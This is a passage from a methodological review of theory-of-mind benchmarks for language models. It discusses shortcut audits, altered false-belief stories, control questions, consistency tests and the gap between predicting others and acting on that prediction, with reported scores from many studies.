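The people in these videos are simulated characters that follow a planner's instructions. They search efficiently, whereas a real person might check the same cupboard twice, get distracted by a phone or forget what they came for. Jin and colleagues accept this because recording people at home is expensive and intrusive, and the footage wouldn't show what anyone believed. They also cite earlier work in which people judged VirtualHome's activities human-like.

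Jin and colleagues also tested BIP-ALM on videos in which three people steered the figure through two new apartments. With LLaMA 2, it scored 77.0% on 120 questions about these videos, about the same as on the videos in which the planner controlled the figure. The method can therefore handle real human choices, at least when the person has an assigned goal and can only walk and open, close or pick up objects.

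No question in either benchmark depends on a face or a tone of voice, and MuMA-ToM shows speech as captions. There is no hesitation or smile that might reveal Jessica's intentions. The characters' goals all concern household objects, not social aims such as impressing a guest or avoiding an argument. Jin and colleagues planned to add desires, emotions and constraints in a later version. Shi and colleagues defend synthetic scenes because they allow large-scale testing, but they also want to test models on real video and on groups of more than two. Later benchmarks such as ToM-SSI and SoMi-ToM include more characters.

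In a scene with only two people, every remark has one listener. At the lunch, Dave has two, and he may want Peter to take "Oh, Karin, surely" at face value and Karin to recognise it as cover for her secret. Asking whether Dave is helping or hindering "the other person" would miss this, because the same words can mislead Peter and help Karin.

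## Checking whether a high score comes from a shortcut

The self-contradictory options in MuMA-ToM's item about Sarah and the book are an example of a shortcut, a pattern that lets a model find the right answer without reasoning about Sarah's mind. Five checks can help show whether a model's score depends on shortcuts, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work.

### Take away the story or one of the inputs

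The easiest check is to give the model the questions and options without the story. Its score should fall to chance. If it still gets 70% of two-option questions right, the wording reveals some of the answers. Papers on theory-of-mind benchmarks seldom report this score, but some report how a model scores when one of two inputs is removed.

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this with the text and video of MMToM-QA. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80% of the benchmark and tested it on the other 20%, about 120 questions. "Plain fine-tuning" in the table means training the model to give the correct answer directly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning first and receives a reward when its final answer is correct.

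| | Text only | Text and video |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4 | 45.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 73.0 | 74.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 83.3 |

After plain fine-tuning, the video helped the model answer only one or two more questions correctly, so the score of 74.3% is not evidence that the model could follow what it saw. After reinforcement learning, the video added about six correct answers. In Jin and colleagues' study, people gained about ten percentage points from the video.

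The scores after training may also be too high. MMToM-QA has several questions about each video. If Zhong and colleagues split the questions into training and test sets without keeping those about the same video together, the model had already trained on other questions about almost every test video.

A score that stays high when an evaluator removes an input is easier to interpret than one that falls. For example, GPT-4V's lower score on Triangle-COPA's video frames probably reflects trouble recognising the actions rather than a lack of social common sense. An evaluator can also alter an input instead of removing it, as in the test that reversed the order of the Frith-Happé stills.

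### Look for rules that predict the answer key

Zhong and colleagues trained a model on Hi-ToM's stories about nested beliefs. The model did better on third- and fourth-order questions (over 95%) than on first- and second-order ones (89.5%), although deeper nesting should be harder. This made them suspicious, so they checked by hand and found that the answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left.

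Suppose Nathan, Emma and Jack are in a room with some beans in a crate. Nathan leaves, and Emma moves the beans to an envelope. Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are? The answer is the crate, because Nathan doesn't know about the move. The rule gives this answer without reference to Emma or Jack.

Now suppose Jack leaves first, Emma moves the beans, and then Nathan leaves. Nathan knows that Jack missed the move, so the answer is still the crate, but the rule gives the envelope. Since the rule is right 99% of the time on third- and fourth-order questions, Hi-ToM must contain very few questions like this. Adding more of them would make the rule less accurate.

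Zhong and colleagues then automated the search for shortcuts. They have a language model read a small sample of questions with their answers and propose rules, such as "choose the last container mentioned". They then turn each rule into a short program and run it on other questions from the same benchmark. A rule counts as a shortcut if it beats both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts this way.

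Four of the eight benchmarks they checked had shortcuts.

| Benchmark | Rules | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the first person named in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For a room, name the only or most prominent one in the story. For a container, name the last one mentioned, or the first if the question is about the beginning | 91% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the final container. If it refers to the beginning, name the first | 75% |
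| FANToM | If the question is whether someone knows something, answer "yes" if their name appears in the short conversation. If it is about a fact, reject the option that the text "does not provide" it | 86% of the questions these rules cover |

The ExploreToM figure comes mostly from two rules. The room rule is right 98% of the time and covers 58% of the questions, while the container rule is right 72% of the time and covers the other 42%. Together they score 0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 = 87%, and the rule about beginnings adds four points.

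The ToMi rules are less damaging than they seem. Naming the final container correctly answers the control question "Where is the apple really?", but ToMi's story-accuracy scoring would fail a model that got only the control questions right. FANToM's all-correct score offers similar protection. Each set concerns a fact that somebody missed, so a model that answered "yes" for nearly everyone would fail most sets.

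A model can score well on a benchmark that has a shortcut without using the shortcut. On all four benchmarks, the rules score more than ten points higher than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o can't have been following them consistently. Zhong and colleagues accept these benchmarks for evaluation and object mainly to training on them. An evaluator can check whether a particular model follows a rule by looking at the questions the rule gets wrong. The Hi-ToM rule fails on about 30 of the benchmark's 600 questions. A model that follows the rule will miss all of these, while a model that tracks beliefs should do about as well on them as on other similar questions.

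The audit also checks whether surface features, such as an option's length or its overlap with the story, predict which option is correct. It scores each feature from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association) and flags a benchmark if the average score reaches 0.15. Averaging can hide a serious flaw. If the longer of two options is correct 80% of the time, length scores 0.28. If the only other feature predicts nothing, the average is 0.14 and the benchmark passes. Applying the threshold to each feature separately would avoid this.

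OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM passed the audit, which means only that no rule the language model proposed scored high enough to count as a shortcut. A test with two equally common answers would pass even if a rule scored 69% on it. A search for simple rules would also probably miss self-contradictory options like those in Sarah's item.

### What models learn from questions with shortcuts

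To see how shortcuts affect training, Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ExploreToM, which has shortcuts, and separately on OpenToM, a set of generated stories that passed their audit.

| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 | 46.4 | 67.5 |
| ExploreToM, plain fine-tuning | 95.8 | 34.2 | – | – |
| ExploreToM, reinforcement | 94.3 | 35.3 | – | – |
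| OpenToM, plain fine-tuning | 63.5 | – | 83.1 | 56.8 |
| OpenToM, reinforcement | 71.0 | – | 89.1 | 70.4 |

Training on ExploreToM raised the model's score on that benchmark by more than 30 points but lowered its Hi-ToM score by eight or nine. After reinforcement learning on OpenToM, the model improved on both of the other benchmarks. Clean data alone did not produce this improvement, since plain fine-tuning on OpenToM lowered the model's ToMATO score by 11 points.

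The table may overstate the benefit of clean data, because part of the nine-point gain on ExploreToM could come from that benchmark's shortcuts. The remaining gain, on ToMATO, is three points. The harm from training on ExploreToM is also uncertain, because Sclar and colleagues found that such training instead improved their Llama model's Hi-ToM score. The two studies used different models and training sets, and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

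Which training method scored higher also depended on the benchmark. Plain fine-tuning scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning on ExploreToM but six points lower on OpenToM.

Lu and colleagues had compared the same two methods in April 2025, using ExploreToM questions and others made with Hi-ToM's generator. The training questions went up to third-order beliefs. These are the scores on 600 new fourth-order questions:

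| Qwen model | Before training | Reinforcement | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

GPT-4o scored 46.2% on these questions, about 40 points less than a half-billion-parameter model scored after brief training. The smaller models reached their scores with very little reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on Hi-ToM became 88% shorter on average, while its accuracy rose from 41% to 79%. The two smallest models often just repeated the final answer in place of reasoning.

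The long-context 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, wrote out who had seen what. Lu and colleagues tested whether this reasoning was useful by giving it to GPT-4o mini with the concluding sentence removed. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 30.5% to above DeepSeek-V3's 58.7%, so the reasoning must have contained information about the answers.

Lu and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks may not require a model to simulate anyone's mental states. The rule that Zhong and colleagues later found in Hi-ToM would explain how a model could pass without doing so, since it lets the model ignore everyone except the first person named. The rule works the same way at every depth of nesting, so a model that learned it from third-order questions would also pass fourth-order ones. Success at an untrained depth therefore may not reflect general skill.

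### Change the story so that the answer changes

A model that follows the story should change its answer when a detail changes what a character believes. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested this on GPT-3.5, which had done well on standard false-belief stories. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made small changes that removed the reason for this belief.

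| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing definite | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to details that don't matter. When the transparent-bag story continued with "She loves eating", the model favoured popcorn. When Ullman accidentally typed two spaces before one of the sentences, it favoured chocolate.

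Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy answers, and nobody would say it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

A model may fail an altered story for reasons other than poor reasoning about minds, though. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find out why models failed it. Models often did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Hu and colleagues recommend separate control questions to test such extra demands, since a person who didn't know the word "transparent" would fail too.

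GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and later models handle most of these changes. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles in January 2026, because models might have trained on Ullman's. They gave one point for a correct answer with a correct explanation, and half a point if the model came close or corrected a mistake when asked to explain. The table separates from the rest the two stories in which the character could see the moved object when entering the room.

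| Model | Five other stories (out of 10) | Moved object in plain view (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

The two Claude rows are the best evidence that reasoning helps, because they compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes because the label "would override his memory". When asked why, it changed its answer to toys and got half a point. That score is generous, because the question may have hinted that the first answer was wrong.

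Every model did badly when the moved object was in plain view. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu can see the flower when he comes back, so the expected answer is that he thinks it is on the suitcase. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered "on the chest". De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene.

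The wording may be part of the problem. Ullman's version includes the sentence "John looks around the room", but the new one states only that Adu enters the room and doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably take the question to be about what Adu expects before he looks. Testing people on the same stories would show how many read it that way.

This test is small, with one story for each kind of change, and a study from the following month is less encouraging. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) report that every model they tested did much worse on altered stories. Step-by-step prompting helped overall but lowered accuracy on some kinds of change.

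Zhong and colleagues ran the same check on a larger scale. They had GPT-5 rewrite stories from OpenToM and ToMATO with the smallest change that would reverse the answer, such as turning "like" into "dislike". The last column in each half of the table gives the smallest possible share of questions that the tested model still got right after the rewrite, out of those it got right before.

| | OpenToM | Rewritten | At least | ToMATO | Rewritten | At least |
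|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0 | 46.0 | 0 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 54 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.1 | 66.0 | 59 | 87.9 | 73.8 | 70 |
| Reinforcement | 89.1 | 81.2 | 79 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 84 |

The two scores set a minimum for how often a model got both versions of a story right. On OpenToM, the model trained by reinforcement missed 10.9% of the original stories and 18.8% of the rewritten ones. Even if it never missed both versions of the same story, it got both right in 100 − 10.9 − 18.8 = 70.3% of cases, which is 79% of the 89.1% of original stories it got right. Counting the pairs directly would be more informative, especially for the untrained model, whose stable scores of 45% and 46% are possible even if it never got both versions right.

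The model trained with plain fine-tuning lost 17 points on the rewritten OpenToM stories, about twice as many as the model trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the fine-tuned model's 83.1% score therefore came from patterns that stopped working when one detail changed. Zhong and colleagues also found that most of the reinforcement-trained model's remaining errors were on rewrites that left the correct answer ambiguous.

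### Add control questions

Factual questions reveal whether a model has lost track of the object, and true-belief stories reveal whether it assumes everyone is mistaken. Scores on a reworded version of ToMi, which de Haan and colleagues also took from Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper, show why a test needs both true-belief and false-belief stories.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
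| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its score on false-belief stories rose from mediocre to nearly perfect, but its score on true-belief stories fell by as much, so its average didn't change. The extra reasoning made it more inclined to treat characters as mistaken without making it better at telling which ones were, though it would seem much better if tested only on false-belief stories. GPT-4o was more inclined to treat characters as correct. With more effort, o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true-belief stories and stayed above 95% on false-belief ones, so the trade-off doesn't occur in every model.

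Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used a design that controls for several cues at once. They had 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each scenario had 16 versions, because four things varied independently:

- whether the first character was present for the move
- which of the two places the story mentioned first
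- which place it mentioned last
- whether the final sentence described what the character thinks or where the character looks

A reader who always picks the first place mentioned, or always the last, scores 50% on this set. The 41 open-weight models averaged 56.4%, and the best reached 74.5%. Only 14 of the 41 reliably changed their answers according to whether the character had seen the move. The 613 people who took the test, each reading one passage, scored 82.7%. The sample leaves out the strongest commercial models.

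Control questions also need checking. In FANToM's two-option factual questions, the option saying that the text "does not provide" the information is always wrong. A model that learned to reject this option would get all of these questions right without reading the conversation, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had understood the facts.

### Check that predictions and explanations fit together

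If someone predicts that a person who dislikes apples will walk past a box of apples, they should also suspect that a person who walks past the box dislikes apples. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent in this way. The tests were run in November 2024 on the 13 May 2024 version of the model.

In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what was in the containers, what Jason believed was in them and which fruit he liked, which gave 243 combinations. For each one, they recorded the probabilities GPT-4o gave to Jason opening the box and opening the basket. Its predictions were closer to those of a rule-based model that weighs beliefs, desires and effort than to those of simpler models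 that ignore one of these. Judging by this test alone, GPT-4o seemed to reason much as people do.

Muchovej and colleagues then set the same problem at a film festival. The near box became a film starting in five minutes, the distant basket became one starting in 90 minutes, and the fruits became two genres, action and romance. Each film lasts two hours, so Jason can't see both. Every fruit question has an exact counterpart, and a model with one general understanding of choice should answer both alike. They measured how closely GPT-4o's answers in the two settings correlated, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

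| Question | Correlation between settings |
|---|---|
| What will he do? | 0.48 |
| What does he believe? | 0.78 |
| What does he like? | 0.18 |
| What does he believe and like? | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about belief carried over well. But a perfect correlation may be too much to expect, because waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. Someone who dislikes action films might cross a room for an orange but not wait another 85 minutes for a romance.

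The consistency test avoids this problem because it compares answers within one setting. As an invented example, suppose Jason believes that the box contains only apples and the basket only oranges, and he walks to the basket. Before he moves, his three possible tastes are equally likely.

| What Jason likes | Model's prediction that he walks to the basket | What the walk should imply |
|---|---|---|
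| Only oranges | 0.90 | 90% |
| Both | 0.08 | 8% |
| Only apples | 0.02 | 2% |

The model's predictions imply a 90% probability that Jason likes only oranges. If it answers "probably both" when asked directly what he likes, that answer is inconsistent with its predictions. Muchovej and colleagues also used a more lenient test, in which they told the model the taste it had inferred and asked what Jason would do. A model that answered "both" would pass if it now predicted the basket, even though it had given the wrong probabilities.

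GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it lacks a theory of mind in the strict sense of a single causal model that both predicts and explains behaviour. They require perfect or near-perfect consistency but don't report how consistent people are, so it isn't clear how many people would meet that standard. They expect other models to perform similarly, but they tested only GPT-4o, which was two and a half years old by late 2026.

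### Whether a shortcut can count as theory of mind

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that if language models pass the standard tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people. Ullman replied that this is a false choice, because people judge one another by more than their answers. They also have reasons to think that other people's minds work in a certain way. For example, a person who wishes a passer-by a nice day may be friendly, but a recording of the same words isn't. By this argument, a model could pass every altered story without having theory of mind, and the tests could still be valid for children.

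Hu and colleagues make a similar point with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching its own forehead is a sign that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. The test would still be useful for children, because nobody has programmed them that way.

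De Haan and colleagues take the opposite view, that a model has a skill if it acts as though it does. On this view, a model can fail an altered story because it uses an ability unreliably, not because it lacks the ability.

Supporters of this view can also point out that people use shortcuts. Trott and colleagues found that people were more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence began "John thinks" than when it began "John looks". The choice of verb has no bearing on what John saw, but people often say "he thinks" when they believe he is wrong. The models had the same bias, and the effect in people fell almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Hu and colleagues note that people also do worse on some of the altered stories, so a model's mistake on those stories doesn't by itself show that the model works differently from a person.

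People followed a cue in the wording, but they also kept track of what John knew. Whether he had seen the move affected their answers much more than it affected those of any model in the study.

The dispute is partly about what "having theory of mind" means. Hu and colleagues ask first whether a model gives the answers that people give, and second whether it reaches them by the same computation. Most of the positive evidence concerns the first question, while studies with altered stories mostly test the second, so both sides can be right about their own evidence. Neither side should be impressed by a model that follows the Hi-ToM rule, because the rule gives the wrong answer when Jack leaves before Nathan. The two sides really disagree only about a model that answers correctly in every new situation but uses a different method from people.

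Someone deciding whether to rely on a model may only need to know how it behaves across a wide range of situations. Hu and colleagues prefer to study the computation behind the behaviour, partly because no test can cover every situation in which people reason about minds. But psychologists don't agree on what the human computation is, so nobody can yet say exactly what a model would have to match. Some think people work backwards from actions to goals and beliefs, as inverse planning does. Others think people imagine what they would do themselves, or go straight from visible features to a judgement.

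Researchers can still look inside a model for signs that it represents beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could identify both where an object really was and where the character believed it to be. Shifting the activity along the directions the classifiers found changed the models' answers, including on tasks the classifiers hadn't been trained on. This suggests that the models represent a character's belief separately from the facts and use that representation in answering. The experiment doesn't show how the models arrive at the belief, and a rule such as "the place where the object was when this person left" could produce the same representation.

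## Answering as an observer and acting on what others know

In most of the tests described so far, the model is outside the scene and answers questions about one of the characters, such as whether Kailey knows the breed of Linda's dog. The model can tell from the question that Kailey's knowledge matters. People in a conversation get no such hint. When Peter asks at lunch who will lead the spring project, Dave has to notice that Peter hasn't heard about Karin's resignation and choose his words accordingly.

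A model that can answer questions about Peter might still fail in Dave's position. It might not think about what Peter knows, or it might work that out but not use it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

### Moving the block that a partner means

In the Director Task, a participant moves objects for a partner, the director, who can't see all of them. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* gave a version of this task to the same nine models that described the Frith-Happé triangles. Each picture shows three coloured blocks on a table, with the director on the far side. A partition hides one block from the director but not from the model.

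In one scene, the blocks are small, medium and large, and the partition hides the large one from the director. When the director says "move the largest block to the right", they must mean the medium block, the largest one they can see. A model that relies on its own view will choose the large block.

For each scene, Zhang, Sun and colleagues asked the models which blocks the director can see. In a separate request they asked which block to move, and in a third they asked both questions, with visibility first. The table shows how many of the twelve scenes each model got right.

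| Model | What the director sees | Which block to move | Which block, after the visibility question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **All nine** | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

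Choosing a block at random would be right a third of the time, so a score of 12.0% means the models were systematically choosing the wrong block. On 77.8% of trials, they chose the one the director couldn't see. There were only twelve scenes, but for a model that scored zero, the top of the 95% Wilson interval is 24%, which is still below chance.

Two sets of control scenes show that the models could see the blocks and understood "largest". In one set there was no partition, and in the other the director sat on the model's side of the table, so the partition hid nothing from either of them. The largest block was the right choice in both sets, and all seven models tested on them chose it at least 11 times out of 12. In scenes like the example, a model could succeed by always choosing the medium block, but Gemini 3.0 Pro got every control scene right too, so it wasn't following that rule.

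Adding a fourth block made little difference. Gemini 3.0 Pro still got all twelve scenes right, five of the other six models still got none right, and Grok 4.3 rose from zero to three. Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' failures weren't caused by having too much to keep track of, although adding one block tests this only mildly.

Asking about visibility first greatly helped several models. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from zero to twelve, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 went from zero to ten. These models could use the director's view but didn't until a question drew attention to it. GPT-5.4 stayed at zero, partly because it named the visible blocks correctly in only three scenes when asked both questions together. Claude Opus 4.7 named them correctly in eight scenes but moved the right block in only two.

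In the main condition, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the 12.0% measures their immediate response. A model that reasons before acting could do much better, as the recovery after the visibility question suggests.

People make this mistake too. When participants had to reach for objects in one version of the task, adults reached for the one their partner couldn't see 24% of the time, and children of about six 52% of the time. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compare models with people by subtracting the score for moving from the score for seeing. The gap is about 0.44 for adults, 0.59 to 0.72 for children and teenagers, and 0.59 for the nine models together. This measure can mislead, because Kimi K2.6 has a gap of 0.42, close to that of adults, but it was poor at seeing and never moved the right block. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had perfect scores, has a gap of zero. The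 human figures also come from older studies with different materials, and nobody has given these twelve scenes to people.

### Mouldy crisps at the checkout

The same gap appears in stories. In an example from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

- **Mental state:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No)
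- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay)
- **Judgement:** She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (Yes)

The benchmark has 1,147 two-sentence stories of this kind, in ten settings such as second-hand sales, locked phones and medical products. Unlike many false-belief stories, they avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so a model has to know that people can't see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three annotators all judged valid in every respect. They tested 21 models, including these:

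| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but it predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 64% of the time. Its judgements were less accurate than guessing. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions.

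In one published example, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o wrongly predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control instead of offering to help. Its written reasoning went from the danger of the snake to the neighbour's concern for safety and did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

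Part of the gap may come from how Gu and colleagues set up the questions. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the mental-state question is always "no" and the right judgement is always "reasonable". A model biased towards negative answers would do well on the mental-state question and badly on the judgement question. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on mental states, which looks more like this bias than an understanding of what shoppers can know. Adding true-belief stories, such as one where the mould is visible through a clear bag, would distinguish the two. A bias towards "no" can't explain the low behaviour scores, though, because the behaviour question offers a choice between two actions.

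Gu and colleagues also tried three ways of helping the models. The least effective was a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, which changed no score by more than about six points. The other two had larger effects:

| | Behaviour: no help | Step-by-step prompt | Reminder | Judgement: no help | Step-by-step prompt | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 39.4 | 84.1 |
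| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 |

The reminder put the mental-state question and the model's own answer into the prompt. For predicting behaviour, it worked much better than step-by-step reasoning, so the models had the relevant knowledge but often didn't use it without being reminded. For judgements, the reminder was enough only for Claude. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the strong results of DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview suggest that newer reasoning models may have closed more of the gap.

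### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

SimpleToM's questions are still about someone else's behaviour, and the model never has to act. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this makes most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models "broken". They call predicting others "literal" theory of mind and adapting one's own behaviour to a partner "functional" theory of mind. People who can predict a partner usually act on the prediction, so their answers to test questions are also evidence of how they will act. Riemer and colleagues argue that this may not be true of language models.

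Their main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that repeats the same move for 100 rounds. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure how well a player adapts by its regret:

regret per round = (points from the best replies − points scored) / number of rounds

If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always chooses paper scores 100 and has a regret of zero. A player who chooses all three moves equally often scores about zero, which gives a regret of about (100 − 0) / 100 = 1. The table compares three models with a simple program that learns by trial and error which move scores best.

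| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but played little better than at random. The distilled DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, predicted far fewer but played slightly better than the learning program.

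A critic could reply that choosing paper against rock has little to do with minds, and Riemer and colleagues' own results support this. When they told Llama 3 70B exactly what the opponent was about to play, its regret was still 0.24, three times that of the learning program. The model had nothing left to infer about the opponent, so the remaining errors must have come from choosing the reply. The learning program scores well without representing what anyone believes or wants, so a good score doesn't require theory of mind, and the game isn't a valid test by Quesque and Rossetti's mentalizing requirement.

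Riemer and colleagues accept that a good player needs no explicit model of its opponent, because they define theory of mind by what it achieves. They also accept that prediction is enough when a model only gives people information for their own decisions. They worry about someone who sees a high score on a question-and-answer test and then lets the model act. It matters little to that person whether the model fails because it misreads its partner or because it chooses badly.

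The argument is therefore an objection to using these benchmarks to decide whether a model can act, but not to using them to measure prediction. A test of action also needs a control that helps identify the cause of a failure. One such control is to tell the model the opponent's next move, and SimpleToM's reminder serves a similar purpose.

Reasoning doesn't remove the gap in every game. Against partners that respond to the player's own moves, the distilled DeepSeek model had a regret of 0.91 in rock, paper, scissors, compared with 0.22 for the learning program. In a coordination game with similar partners, it did better than the program (0.05 compared with 0.47).

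Later benchmarks have adopted this distinction. *DialToM* (2026) has separate tasks for identifying mental states in a dialogue and for using them to forecast how it will continue. *EnactToM* (2026) puts agents in a simulated environment where they must decide whom to inform and when. On its hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. None of the seven models completed any hard task on all three attempts. This result adds little information, because a model with a 6.7% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt would do so three times in a row only about once in 3,300 tries.

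### Agreeing on a word without talking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the best move depends on what each player knows. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words. They win if they choose the same word, but they can't communicate, so they need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it.

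In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and both know that the tailor knows about the surgeon |
| Neither | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

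Both players learn from the prompt who knows what. A player can find "stitches" by word association alone, but finding the other two answers requires them to distinguish what they know from what their partner knows.

Rocca and colleagues tested two models from Google's Gemini 3.1 family and twelve open-weight models with 1 to 31 billion parameters. Each model played ten scenarios under the three conditions with three prompts, for a total of 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly 100% of the time, whether both players or only one knew the other's profession. With only one player informed, most of the other models succeeded in about 20–30% of games. Two players picking at random would both choose the expected word 6.25% of the time (1/4 × 1/4), so these models did only somewhat better than chance.

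Most failures in this condition came from the informed player, who chose a word for their own profession or the shared one. In one published trace, the model playing the tailor wrote, contrary to the prompt, that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, and chose "fabric". In other games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still didn't coordinate.

When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that prompt. With it, most models still succeeded in only 10–30% of games. The most common mistake was to choose a word for their own profession.

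The benchmark has no human baseline, which matters most in this last condition. "Bicycle" stands out as the only word unrelated to the others, but "stitches" also stands out because it goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel". Two people who both chose "stitches" would win the game, but the benchmark wouldn't count that as the expected result. Rocca and colleagues plan to test pairs of people, which would show whether people choose the expected words.

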